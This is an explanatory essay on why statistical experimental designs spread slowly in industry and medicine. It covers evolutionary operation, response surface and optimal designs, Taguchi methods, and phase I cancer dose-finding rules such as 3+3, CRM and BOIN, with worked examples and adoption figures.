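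The changes have to be small to keep the product saleable, so their effects are hard to detect. After *r* cycles with two factors, each effect has variance σ²/*r*. An effect half as large as the noise in a single run therefore takes 16 cycles, or 80 runs, to reach twice its standard error. If the manager allowed changes twice as large, and the effect doubled with them, 4 cycles would be enough. The time needed to detect an effect depends heavily on how much deliberate variation the manager will accept.

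Evolutionary operation needs almost no extra material or equipment, yet few plants adopted it. Hahn and Dershowitz (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation To‐Day*, surveyed people about their experience with it and found that respondents thought companies should use it much more than they did. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, described applications in chemical manufacturing but agreed that it was not widely used. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, searched a database of publications from 2000 to 2014 and found 107 on evolutionary operation and 37,135 on response surface methodology. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap in use, because plants rarely publish their routine adjustments, but it is consistent with the earlier reports.

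Rutten thinks that hand calculation was the main obstacle in the first two decades, when most applications had only two or three factors. Computers have since removed that obstacle. He also notes that Box gave no firm rule for when to end a phase or where to move next. Box left these decisions to a committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician, so a scheme meant to spare technical staff still needed some of their time.

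Torbeck (2012), in *Tools in Waiting*, blames management. He writes that companies had often spent years getting a process to an acceptable level, and that even if that level was poor, managers would not let anyone experiment with it, least of all the operators. This is one consultant's opinion, but it would explain why the cheaper method spread less. A laboratory chemist's job is to vary things, so she can use response surface methods once she or a colleague knows how. In a plant, the manager must also agree to disturb a working process, and he will probably take the blame if a batch goes wrong.

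### Use by the 1980s

Myers and colleagues asked industrial statisticians and researchers how their companies used response surface methods, and promised most of them anonymity. A tobacco company used the methods as a primary tool in researching nearly every new product. A large, diversified chemical company had many professional statisticians, a thorough programme to teach its scientists and engineers experimental design, and its own software to help non-statisticians plan and analyse experiments. At a food company, experimenters sometimes resisted the central composite design because setting each factor at five levels required awkward adjustments to the equipment.

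Despite these examples, Myers and colleagues judged that response surface methods were used far less than they could have been. They blamed poor software, weak contact between universities and industry, and a lack of training, since very few statistics departments taught a course on the subject. They were also less likely to have spoken to companies with no statistician, so use across industry as a whole may have been even lower.

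One chemical company in their account used a slightly modified form of evolutionary operation, and had tried steepest ascent with little success. Its hardest problem was getting experimenters to commit to a way of combining several responses, such as yield, purity and cost, into one figure to improve. A design can't settle this, because the right combination depends on what the company wants.

### Orders from the top: Taguchi and Six Sigma

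Box had won over ICI's chemists by joining their teams. In the 1980s, employees of American manufacturers began to hear about designed experiments from their own executives. In *An Interview to George Box* (Peña, 2000), Box said that senior people from Ford and other companies had gone to Japan to learn why they were losing so much of their market. They found that Japanese companies used designed experiments widely, and that an engineer, Genichi Taguchi, had built a system of product design around them. Box said the executives came back "oversold" and began to suggest that anyone who wasn't using Taguchi methods should be fired. Myers and colleagues found it ironic that Japanese statisticians were now teaching American companies designs based largely on concepts developed in the United States years earlier.

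Taguchi wanted products that work well under conditions the maker can't control. A detergent, for example, should clean properly even if the customer's water is too cool. In a typical Taguchi experiment, the engineer lists recipes (the inner array) and washing conditions (the outer array), then tests every recipe under every condition. The engineer computes a signal-to-noise ratio from each recipe's results and picks the recipe with the best ratio.

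Statisticians objected to the ratio because it combines the mean and the variability, which an engineer needs to see separately. One common version divides the squared mean by the variance, so a recipe with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 gets the same score as one with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. Box preferred to estimate the individual effects, which cannot be recovered from the ratio. If *c* is the detergent's sensitivity to temperature under the existing recipe, and *C* is the change in that sensitivity for each extra unit of some ingredient, then the detergent becomes insensitive to temperature when *c* + *Cx* = 0, which gives the amount *x* to add.

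The crossed lists can also be wasteful. Three ingredients at two levels make eight recipes, and two washing conditions at two levels make four environments, so testing every recipe in every environment takes 32 runs. The 16-run fraction described earlier would be enough, even to estimate the interactions between ingredients and conditions.

Engineers also often analysed the results wrongly. If they mix one batch of a recipe and wash several loads with it, all those loads share that batch's peculiarities, so the experiment has two sizes of error, as Eden's potato trial did when Fisher first analysed it. Box (1991), in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, complained that Taguchi's writing encouraged people to think of statistics as a "one-shot" exercise, the idea that had put ICI's chemists off forty years before.

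The practical defense of Taguchi's methods is that manufacturers used them. Box granted that they had stimulated "tremendous interest in statistics" in industry, although he thought the ideas unoriginal and some of the methods inefficient or wrong. A company that had been changing one factor at a time could still gain by switching to them. Even the 32-run detergent experiment, a full factorial in five factors, needs only a third as many runs as a one-factor-at-a-time plan of equal precision. That saving doesn't excuse the faulty analysis, which could lead an engineer to the wrong recipe however many runs he made.

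Six Sigma made this kind of pressure from above more systematic. Motorola launched the programme in the 1980s and General Electric took it up in the mid-1990s. Employees train for certificates called belts. Green belts run improvement projects alongside their ordinary jobs, while black belts usually do so full time. Each project has five stages (define, measure, analyse, improve and control), and designed experiments belong mainly to the fourth. General Electric required the training for promotion into management and tied part of its executives' bonuses to the programme. A plant in such a company gets someone on site with statistical training and a manager with a personal reason to let that person change things. But many projects can reach their targets with simple charts and measurements, so fewer people run designed experiments than hold belts.

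### Chemists and chemical engineers

The chemical industry was also divided by profession. C&EN (2013), the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, reported friction between chemical engineers, who wanted tools for varying several variables at once, and laboratory chemists, who had learned to change one at a time. Anderson of Stat-Ease told the magazine that engineers generally have more statistical training and tend to carry methods from one industry to another. Rudolf Hanko, chief executive of the Swiss company Siegfried, said uptake had been very slow because designed experiments go against what chemists learn in graduate school, where they look for a cause and its consequence.

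Some of the resistance came from professional pride. Julia O'Neill, a chemical engineer who had moved from the chemical maker Rohm and Haas to the drug company Merck, had heard people say that "statistics are for people who don't know the science". She disagreed, and Box would have too, because he expected scientific knowledge to guide every stage. Scott Allen, a chemist at the polymer company Novomer, first thought of designed experiments as a tool for scaling up a process. When he used them to study a new catalyst, he found that one factor affected its activity very differently from before, and his team re-examined the fundamentals of the reaction.

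James Dailey, a chemist, had worked at BASF for about twenty years but had run his first designed experiment only a few years earlier. He was testing an ingredient for dishwasher detergent, which could take hundreds of runs by the usual methods and took about 20 with a design. He said the technique had not been popular in the industry until about 2008. But Myers, Montgomery and colleagues had written in 2004 that response surface methods were widely used, especially in the chemical and process industries. Both could be right if process engineers had used the methods for decades while bench chemists had not. Most of the magazine's sources sold the software or were satisfied customers, so the successes it reports are probably better than average, but these sources had no obvious reason to exaggerate how slowly the method had spread.

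Dailey named two obstacles he had faced. He had no statistical training, and when he started, all the software was on a central computer. Novomer overcame the lack of training by hiring a research director who had used the method at Eastman Kodak and whose brother worked for the software supplier JMP. Allen began to learn the method after the director joined.

Novomer's case is evidence that a company can start using experimental design when a trained person arrives. The evidence that companies stop when such a person leaves is much weaker. DuPont taught experimental design to its own staff and, from the 1970s into the 1990s, to researchers from other companies. Bradley Jones of JMP told C&EN that the chemical industry led the field into the 1970s but later fell behind others, semiconductors in particular. A shrinking supply of trained people could explain this, but Jones did not give that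 reason, and the industry may have fallen behind only because others moved faster. Showing that use lapses would require following a plant before and after it lost its statistician or a sympathetic manager, which neither Jones's account nor Novomer's does.

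## Why a design that is optimal on paper can be a poor choice

Some people who rejected optimal designs understood them well. Early in a project, the model that such a design assumes is often a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the design can perform worse than one that looks wasteful.

### A straight line that may be curved

Suppose the chemist wants to know how yield changes with temperature alone. She codes her temperature range to run from x = −1 to x = +1 and expects a straight line. If she places her N runs symmetrically, the variance of the estimated slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared x values. A run at either end adds 1 to that sum and a run anywhere else adds less, so the D-optimal plan puts half the runs at each end. The slope then has variance σ²/N. If she instead puts a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and +1, the sum falls to 2N/3 and the variance rises to 1.5σ²/N.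 She would then need 50% more runs to estimate the slope with the same precision.

Suppose the yield really follows φ₀ + φ₁x + φ₂x². At both ends x² equals 1, so a line through the two ends has an expected height of φ₀ + φ₂ at the centre, where the true yield is φ₀. The line is therefore off by φ₂ there on average, however many runs she makes. Say φ₂ is −2 percentage points and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 12 runs, the line's estimate at the centre is 2 points too low on average, with a standard error of 0.29. With 1,200 runs it is still 2 points too low, but the standard error is 0.029, so she is much more confident in an equally wrong estimate. She cannot detect this error from the results, because a straight line fits any two averages perfectly.

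With equal thirds, she can estimate φ₂ by subtracting the average at the middle from the average at the ends. This estimate has variance 4.5σ²/N. With 12 runs its standard error is 0.61, so a curvature of 2 points would be more than three standard errors from zero. She can then add a squared term to her model, and the error at the centre will shrink as she makes more runs.

Equal thirds can be the better plan even if she never looks for curvature. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, gives the expected squared error of the fitted line at any point x as

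σ²/N × (1 + x²/τ) + φ₂²(τ − x²)²,

where τ is the average of x² over the runs, which is 1 for the ends-only plan and 2/3 for equal thirds. The first term comes from noise. The second is bias, the error from fitting the wrong model, and N does not appear in it. Averaged over the whole interval, the error is 1.33σ²/N + 0.53φ₂² for the ends-only plan and 1.5σ²/N + 0.2φ₂² for equal thirds. Equal thirds therefore wins whenever the curvature is larger than about 0.71σ/√N. With 12 runs and noise of 1 point, that is a curvature of only 0.2 points, which few chemists could rule out in advance.

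### Bias against variance

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, worked out how far apart runs should be when a straight line is only an approximation. They assumed that every model is wrong to some extent, and they distinguished the region the experimenter cares about from the usually much larger region in which the apparatus can run. If noise were the only source of error, the best plan would be to run at the limits of the apparatus, because widely separated runs give the most precise slope. A chemist interested in yields between 140 and 160 °C would then have to run her reactor as cold and as hot as it could go. Box and Draper thought experimenters were right to find this absurd.

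They measured a plan's spread by the root-mean-square distance of its runs from the centre, on a scale where the region of interest ends at 1. They then found the spread that gives the smallest average error when the experimenter fits a straight line but the true relationship is quadratic.

| Source of error | Best spread |
|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.58 |
| Bias and noise equal | 0.62 |
| Noise four times bias | 0.72 |
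| Noise only | As wide as possible |

When bias and noise matter equally, the best plan is nearly the same as the one an experimenter would choose by ignoring noise. If a third of the runs are made at each of three settings, a spread of 0.62 puts those settings at about −0.76, 0 and +0.76. Box and Draper suggested that designers who had to ignore one kind of error might do better to ignore noise. They found similar results with several factors. The best designs in that case include two-level factorials with added centre runs, the kind of plan chemists already used in the first stage of response surface work.

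The result depends on how large the bias is. Box and Draper assumed that a sensible experimenter picks a range over which bias and noise contribute about equally, an idea they admitted was "not very precise". Over a narrow range with very noisy results, a wider plan is better. They also assumed that the experimenter will keep the straight line. Someone willing to add a squared term has less bias to worry about and more need for runs that can reveal curvature. Wiens adds that bias outweighs noise once an experiment is large enough, so choosing the wrong model matters most in the largest experiments.

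### Kiefer's paper and Box's objection

Optimal design is older than most of the methods it was supposed to replace. In 1918 Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician working with Karl Pearson, found the designs that minimise the largest prediction variance for polynomials of up to the sixth degree. Atkinson, in *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, calls her paper 35 years ahead of its time. Jack Kiefer developed the modern theory and presented it in 1959 to the Royal Statistical Society in London, where Box and Wilson had introduced response surface methods eight years earlier. He argued, among other things, that the balanced designs experimenters relied on were not always optimal for testing hypotheses.

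Wynn (1992), in *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)*, describes the meeting as a "clash of statistical cultures". K. D. Tocher, who proposed the vote of thanks, said that Kiefer had shown "just how useful mathematics is" in the theory of design. But Kiefer wrote in his reply that he was disappointed that so many comments arose from "a careless reading of my paper". Atkinson notes that Box did not comment.

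In 1999 Box mocked "alphabetically optimal" designs, named after the letters, such as D and G, that label their criteria. He imagined a mathematician who offers an optimal design to anyone who can name the important variables, the exact region of interest and the form of the relationship. Box thought most investigators would answer that they hoped to learn these things from the experiments. He argued that the aim should be for the whole investigation to succeed, and that optimizing each experiment separately would not achieve this.

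He also complained that the runs of a computed plan usually form irregular patterns, which make it hard to see what to try next. In the chemist's eight-run factorial, each of the 12 edges of the cube joins two runs that differ in only one factor, so she can compare them directly. If one corner gives a high yield and the other seven do not, she may suspect that the reaction needs all three conditions at once. This is a good reason to prefer a factorial when one is available, but it isn't an argument against optimality itself, because the same factorial is D-optimal for the simple model in three factors.

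Box did not object to computation either. In the same article he recommended a 20-run plan for finding the few factors that matter among as many as 19. There are 969 possible sets of three factors among 19, and the first results will often leave several sets plausible. Box's collaborators had shown how to calculate the probability that each factor is active, then choose the extra runs expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Their criterion is as mathematical as Kiefer's, but the experimenter applies it after seeing some results and doesn't have to commit to one model.

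### Criteria that allow for doubt

Defenders of optimal design can therefore reply that a user who doubts the model should choose a criterion that accounts for that doubt. For example, the user could choose runs that best discriminate between rival models. After an ends-only experiment, the straight and curved models differ by φ₂(1 − x²), which is largest at x = 0, so the chemist's next runs would go in the middle, where the D-optimal plan had none.

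Another way is to assign probabilities to the terms left out of the model, as a Bayesian would. Draper and Guttman, in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, treated these terms as random and worked out how this affects the choice of design. The chemist then needs only a rough idea of how large the curvature might be. If she expects about *s* in either direction, she can replace φ₂² with *s*² in the two average errors above and pick the plan with the smaller total.

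A robust design instead protects against the worst departure from the model within some limit. The user sets that limit, which determines how much weight the design gives to bias relative to noise. Wiens reports that the best design is often close to the classical optimal plan with its repeated runs spread into clusters of nearby points. If the chemist spread her runs evenly from 0.6 to 1 at the top of the range, and did the same at the bottom, her average error would be almost the same as with equal thirds. This would protect her against a wrong model, but her estimate of the curvature would have more than six times the variance it has with equal thirds, so she would be less likely to notice that the model was wrong.

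D-optimality is meant to give the smallest joint confidence region for the coefficients, but the size of that region also depends on how well the experiment measures its own noise. The criterion achieves its aim if users already know the noise, or if every design they compare would measure it equally well. Gilmour (2021) points out in *Multi-Objective Optimal Design of Experiments* that Kiefer himself stated this condition in 1959.

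Gilmour's example is a 26-run experiment on bread made with cassava flour, with three factors and a quadratic model of 10 coefficients. That leaves 16 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information). The D-optimal plan uses 9 of them to measure noise and 7 to check the model. A second plan, which is optimal when the noise has to be estimated, uses 15 to measure noise and 1 to check the model. Its extra repeats cut the multiplier in the 95 per cent confidence region from 3.18 to 2.59. The D-optimal plan is only 87 per cent efficient by the measure that accounts for estimating the noise, while the second plan is 94 per cent efficient by the ordinary measure. However, the second plan leaves little means of checking whether the quadratic model fits.

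Gilmour therefore combines several criteria, with a weight for each of the experimenter's goals. He sees "no contradiction" between optimal and classical designs, and attributes any conflict to limited computing power or poor choices. He is probably right in principle, but the experimenter has to choose weights as well as a model, which makes the method harder for people who already found it difficult.

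Designs that allow for a wrong model can also need fewer runs. *Low Cost Response Surface Methods for and from Simulation Optimization*, by Allen and Yu, proposed designs based on realistic assumptions about model error. These typically needed half as many runs as the standard response surface designs for similar or lower errors, and had substantially lower errors than D-optimal designs of comparable size. Allen and Yu were promoting their own method, but their comparison is the right one because it measures how far the fitted model is from the truth instead of assuming that the two agree.

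### Where the textbook plan fits

Optimising a design may gain little when the problem has a regular shape. For a quadratic model in two factors that vary independently from −1 to +1, the ordinary three-level factorial has a D-efficiency of 97.4 per cent, according to Atkinson. An optimal design would therefore save fewer than 3 runs in 100, and the factorial is a plan that colleagues will recognise.

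Computed designs are more useful for irregular problems. Atkinson describes a photographic experiment in which some combinations of high and low settings may be impossible, leaving an oddly shaped region with 20 possible combinations. The optimal plan for 20 runs uses only 8 of the combinations and repeats them, whereas an experimenter might naturally try each combination once. Atkinson thinks it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a good plan for such a region without an algorithm. Computed designs also help when the experimenter has to divide the runs into unequal batches, such as 5 on one day and 8 on another.

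A sophisticated design can also be wrong for the field. Yates's *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis* describes a trial of nitrogen and phosphate that used a response surface design borrowed from industry. Yates compared it with an ordinary three-level factorial, with three replicates of each design. The borrowed design had 2 times the variance for the linear effects, 2.5 times for the curvature and 16 times for the interaction, mainly because it had fewer plots at the extremes. The experimenters found the analysis too laborious for a desk calculator and sent the results to Rothamsted, where the staff had to work out new formulas and do some special programming.

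Yates chose an extreme example, and he granted that such designs might suit industry, where errors can be small and each experiment can build on the last. He did not expect one fertiliser trial to find the best dose, which would in any case apply only to that field in that season. Agronomists therefore had better reasons than chemists to refuse this design.

### When the best plan depends on the answer

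So far the chemist could at least compute her plan in advance, because X′X does not depend on the coefficients of a linear model, but in a nonlinear model it usually depends on the parameters she wants to estimate. Suppose the fraction of material that has reacted after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−θt), and she wants to estimate the rate θ. A small change in θ changes this fraction in proportion to t·e^(−θt), so a measurement is most informative when that quantity is largest, at t = 1/θ. She therefore can't choose the best time to measure without already knowing θ.

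Statisticians call a plan locally optimal if it is best for one assumed value of the unknown parameters. If the chemist guesses that θ is 0.1 per minute, her locally optimal plan is to measure every batch at 10 minutes. If θ is really 0.3, the reaction is 95 per cent complete by then and her measurements give only 16 per cent of the available information, so she needs six times as many runs as someone who guessed correctly. If she took half the measurements at 10 minutes and half at 3.3, she would get 58 per cent of the available information if θ is 0.3 and 71 per cent if it is 0.1. Measuring at two times also lets her check the assumed formula, which she can't do with measurements at a single time.

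She could also measure a few batches, estimate θ, and use the estimate to choose the next times. This works well when results come back quickly, but an experimenter who has to fix the whole plan at the start needs either a good guess at θ or a plan that hedges against a wrong one. The same problem arises when choosing comparisons for preference data, because the usual models of a judge's choices are also nonlinear.

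### Practitioners and the definitive screening design

In 2018 a group of statisticians who wanted industry to make more use of optimal designs set out reasons why practitioners might be reluctant. Even they acknowledged that some companies had not widely adopted the designs, and that the research literature had not adequately dealt with several questions. Three years later, Gilmour described a mixed situation in which experimenters increasingly used software to choose designs by optimality criteria, but many still preferred the standard plans.

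In *Statistical designs are the tools you need to overcome your data foraging*, Kay says that definitive screening designs, which researchers happened upon while exploring optimal-design algorithms, became much more successful than optimal designs. He thinks that technical jargon and the number of choices put most scientists and engineers off optimal designs, whereas a definitive screening design is simple and they can use it immediately.

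A definitive screening design for six factors can have 13 runs, twelve of which form six mirror-image pairs. In each pair, one factor stays at its middle setting while the other five are high or low, and the second run reverses every high and low in the first. The thirteenth run has all six factors in the middle. Reversing the sign of every setting x leaves products such as x₁x₂ and squares such as x₁² unchanged. Subtracting one run's result from the other's within a pair therefore cancels the two-factor interactions and the curvature, so they cannot distort the estimates of the main effects.

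Each factor is at its middle setting in three runs, so the design can also reveal curvature, as equal thirds did for the straight line. Its estimates are somewhat less precise. A main-effect coefficient has variance σ²/10, compared with σ²/12 in a balanced 12-run plan that uses only high and low settings. Many experimenters would accept that loss for some protection against a wrong model, which they get without having to specify a model or choose a criterion.

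However, the design can do less than its name suggests. A full quadratic model in six factors has 28 coefficients, and 13 runs are too few to estimate them all. The design works best when only a few effects matter. If many do, the experimenter will need more runs to tell them apart.

Kay had little time on the pilot plant when he used one to study a membrane filtration process with five variables. In 15 runs he learned enough to double its productivity. He gives no figures for how many people use these designs, and he works for the software company JMP, whose Bradley Jones helped invent them. In an interview with JMP, Douglas Montgomery called them perhaps the most important development of the last decade in experimental design, but he also praised software for making optimal design methods easy to use. Another supplier, Stat-Ease, still defaults to an older design. Its *Are optimal response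 surface method (RSM) designs always the optimal choice?* explains that the company's software offers the central composite design first and optimal designs third, and recommends optimal designs "when needed".

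## Pharma: default rules, regulators and ready-made tables

Statisticians have spent more than thirty years trying to persuade cancer doctors to give up an experimental design that anyone can use immediately. Doctors use it in phase I trials, which often have only 20 or 30 patients, to work out how much of a new drug people can tolerate. The trial protocol defines the dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to count against a dose. Doctors usually want to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one at which the risk of such a toxicity is acceptable. Many trials set the acceptable risk at 25 or 30 per cent. The practice of looking for the highest tolerable dose comes from chemotherapy, where doctors expect a higher dose to do more against the tumour.

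In experimental design terms, the dose is the factor, each patient is a run and the response is yes or no. Too high a dose can badly injure a patient, whereas a chemist who runs a reaction too hot only spoils a batch. Too low a dose gives a seriously ill person a treatment that probably won't help. Doctors therefore can't spread patients across the whole range of doses to get the most precise dose-response curve. They start low and decide after every few patients whether to go higher.

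### The 3+3 rule

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes the traditional way to find the maximum tolerated dose, the 3+3 rule. Doctors treat three patients at the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has one. Once two patients at a dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, that dose is too high. The doctors then go back one level and treat more patients there, up to a total of six. If no more than one of the six has a dose-limiting toxicity, that level is the maximum tolerated dose.

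If the true risk of toxicity at a dose is 30 per cent, the probability that none of the first three patients has a toxicity is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the trial then moves up to the next dose. The probability that exactly one has a toxicity is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441, and the trial then moves up if none of the next three does, which again has probability 0.343. The total probability of moving up is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494.

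| True risk of toxicity | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

So at the risk many trials aim for, a trial is about as likely to stop as to move up to the next dose. The chance of stopping too early also grows with each dose tested. If a drug has five low doses that each harm 10 per cent of patients, a trial gets past all five with probability 0.906⁵ = 0.61, so about four trials in ten stop before they reach the sixth dose. The groups are also too small to show much, since even at a true risk of 63 per cent, three patients in a row would avoid toxicity one time in twenty.

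*A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* (North, Kocher and Sasieni, 2019) points out that the rule often uses only the results from the last three or six patients, and that doctors can't adjust it to a different target. Some investigators assume that the rule aims for a toxicity rate just below 33 per cent, but it is stricter and passes over any dose with an observed rate above one in six, according to *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?* (Silva, Yap and colleagues, 2021). In one trial that paper examined, doctors chose a dose at which 1 of 12 patients had a toxicity rather than the next dose up, at which 3 of 12 (25 per cent) did.

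A doctor can learn the 3+3 rule in a minute and apply it without a statistician or a computer, and its caution tends to spare patients toxicities. Doctors can also improvise with it, perhaps too freely. Silva and colleagues found 34 published 3+3 trials with a maximum tolerated dose and usable toxicity data. In ten of them, the investigators had departed from the rule or added a dose after the trial started.

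### Refitting a curve after each group

The continual reassessment method (CRM), which dates from 1990, uses the results from every patient so far. Before the trial, the doctors and a statistician choose a target risk, guess the risk at each dose, and choose a formula for the curve that links dose to risk. After each patient or group, they refit the curve and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

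A trial might test five doses with guessed risks of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 per cent, and a target of 30 per cent. In a common version of the method, the true risk at each dose is the guess raised to a power θ, so one unknown number determines the risk at every dose. The guesses are right if θ is 1, and the drug is milder than expected if θ is 2 and harsher if θ is ½. A real trial would allow a continuous range of values, but these three, equally likely at the start, are enough to show how the method works.

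The trial treats three patients at each of the first three doses, and none has a toxicity. At dose 4, two of three patients have one. To update the probability of each curve, the statistician multiplies it by how likely the results would be under that curve, then rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to one. After the first nine patients, the mild curve has a probability of 71 per cent, the expected one 27 and the harsh one 2. After dose 4, the figures are about 21, 67 and 11. Averaging the curves, weighted by these probabilities, gives the estimates in the last two columns.

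| Dose | Mild curve | Expected curve | Harsh curve | Estimate after 9 patients | Estimate after 12 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 4% | 20% | 45% | 9% | 19% |
| 4 | 9% | 30% | 55% | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 67% | 28% | 42% |

After nine patients, dose 5 was closest to the target, but modern versions of the CRM don't allow a trial to skip a level, so the doctors went to dose 4. After twelve patients, dose 4 is closest, so under the CRM they give the next three patients dose 4 too. Under the 3+3 rule, they would go down to dose 3 and, if three more patients had no toxicity, end the trial and select dose 3.

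A statistician can argue for staying at dose 4 because nine patients had no toxicity at lower doses, so the drug is unlikely to be very toxic. A doctor who has just seen two of three patients badly harmed may not be persuaded, since the argument relies on an assumed curve. The chemist's straight line had the same problem, but the CRM is less exposed to it because it concentrates patients around the target dose and needs the curve to be roughly right only there. Critics had more to object to in the original version, which treated the first patient at the dose favoured by the initial guesses and allowed jumps of several dose levels.

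*Session 1B Slides* (2024), teaching material from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describe the choice doctors had for many years. Rules such as 3+3 are "transparent, easy to implement" but have "poor performance", while model-based designs such as the CRM perform better but are hard to implement and work like a black box.

### The same statistics as a printed table

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), from 2015, moves nearly all the statistics to before the trial. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, explain how it works. The user chooses a target risk φ, a lower risk φ₁ that would mean the dose is too weak, and a higher risk φ₂ that would mean it is too toxic. The recommended values are φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ, so for a target of 30 per cent they are 18 and 42 per cent. Two formulas then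 give the boundaries:

λₑ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))] = 0.236

λ_d = log[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))] = 0.359

At an observed toxicity rate of 0.236, the results are equally likely whether the true risk is 18 or 30 per cent. Doctors raise the dose at or below that rate, because the results then fit a risk of 18 per cent at least as well as 30. By the same reasoning, they lower the dose above 0.359, and between the two boundaries they keep it the same. A further rule removes a dose, and all higher ones, when the probability that its risk exceeds the target is more than 95 per cent. Because patients are counted in whole numbers, these rules fit in a small table.

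| Patients treated at this dose | Go up if toxicities number | Stay | Go down | Go down and drop the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |

For the first three patients, a doctor used to 3+3 would notice hardly any difference. In the example above, doctors move down from dose 4 to dose 3 under both designs. If dose 3 then has no toxicities in six patients, a 3+3 trial would be over, but under BOIN the doctors return to dose 4 and treat more patients there. The BOIN trial continues until it reaches its planned size. The statistician then smooths the observed toxicity rates so that they never fall as the dose rises, and picks the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to the target.

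The doctors still have to wait for each group's results before they treat the next. An extension for toxicities that appear late lets them continue while some results are pending, but its table is longer and they have to add up how long each patient has been observed.

### How much better the newer designs are

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which the researcher sets the true risks and counts how often each design finds the right dose. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on kidney disease, includes 10,000 simulated trials for each of four sets of risks. When the doses carried risks of 0, 30, 40 and 60 per cent, the CRM picked the 30 per cent dose in 62 per cent of trials and 3+3 in 35 per cent. Half of the 3+3 trials settled on the dose with no toxicity because, as calculated above, about half of the trials that reach a 30 per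 cent dose reject it. When the risks were 5, 10, 15 and 30 per cent, the gap was smaller, at 42 against 31 per cent.

The gap can disappear when toxicity rises steeply. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* gives results for a drug whose risk of toxicity jumps from 4 to 20 to 71 per cent between neighbouring doses. The CRM found the right dose in about 76 per cent of trials, as did a rule-based design that adds a third group of three patients, and a rule with groups of four did slightly better. The difference between 20 and 71 per cent is large enough for nearly any sensible design to detect. Under the ordinary 3+3 rule, about half of the patients still received doses that were too low.

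North and colleagues simulated the two-stage design they had created for a pancreatic cancer trial, alongside 3+3 and a version of the CRM for delayed toxicities. When the risk of toxicity rose across the doses from 10 to 50 per cent in steps of ten, the two-stage design found the right dose in 34 per cent of trials, 3+3 in 23 and the CRM in 22. The 3+3 trials used the fewest patients (10 on average, against 12 and 14.5) and caused the fewest toxicities. But they took longest and turned away about ten patients who arrived while doctors were waiting for results, compared with about four for the other designs. In an easier case, where the highest dose was the right one, the CRM succeeded in 64 per cent of trials. The results therefore depend heavily on the scenario, and no design is reliable with a dozen patients.

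Doctors seem to lose little by using a printed dosing table instead of refitting a dose-toxicity curve. *BE-BOIN* reports that its new design, a member of the BOIN family, found the maximum tolerated dose in 55 per cent of simulated trials on average, against 52 per cent for a comparable CRM. The CRM also gave too high a dose to about four more patients per trial. But when the highest dose was the right one, the CRM found it in 87 per cent of trials, against 68 per cent for the new design.

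Some clinical investigators have objected that simulations prove nothing about real trials. Silva and colleagues therefore took 22 published trials that had used 3+3 and applied the newer designs to the recorded toxicities, with a target toxicity rate of 25 per cent. The CRM recommended a higher dose than doctors had originally chosen in nine trials and a lower one in one, while BOIN recommended a higher dose in eight. In most of those eight trials, the originally chosen dose had shown no toxicity. The comparison shows that the choice of design changes the recommended dose, but it can't prove which dose was right because nobody knows the true risks in these trials. When the team re-ran the trials from the start, they had to invent about half of the patient results for the CRM and a quarter for BOIN, because the new designs assigned patients to doses the original trials had barely used.

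North and colleagues also cite van Brummelen and colleagues, who compared 11 published model-based trials with 161 rule-based ones. The model-based trials were shorter, needed fewer patients and had a lower percentage of toxicities. Eleven trials is a small sample, and teams with a good statistician may also run better trials in other ways.

### Counting who uses what

Reviewers have counted designs in very different sets of trials. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues looked at the first human trials of targeted cancer drugs (*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, 2012). Villacampa, Patel and colleagues read full protocols on the American trial registry (*Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, 2023). Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues searched the same registry for Bayesian methods in cancer trials of every phase (*Use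 of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, 2025). The highest figure comes from a study by Bhamidipati and colleagues in *JCO Oncology Advances*. Vivek Subbiah, a co-author, summarised its results in *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (OncoDaily).

| Cancer trials examined | Number | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, published 1991–2006 | 1,235 | Model-based 1.6% | Review cited by Li and colleagues |
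| Phase I, published 2008–2014 | About 1,700 | Model-based 5.4% | Review cited by Li and colleagues |
| Phase I, published 2012–2014 | 172 | Model-based 6.4% | Review cited by North and colleagues |
| First human trials of targeted drugs, published in the decade to 2012 | 84 | 3+3 49%, modified CRM 7% | Le Tourneau and colleagues |
| Dose escalation, published 2020–2022 | 218 | 3+3 74%, model-based about 10% | Li and colleagues |
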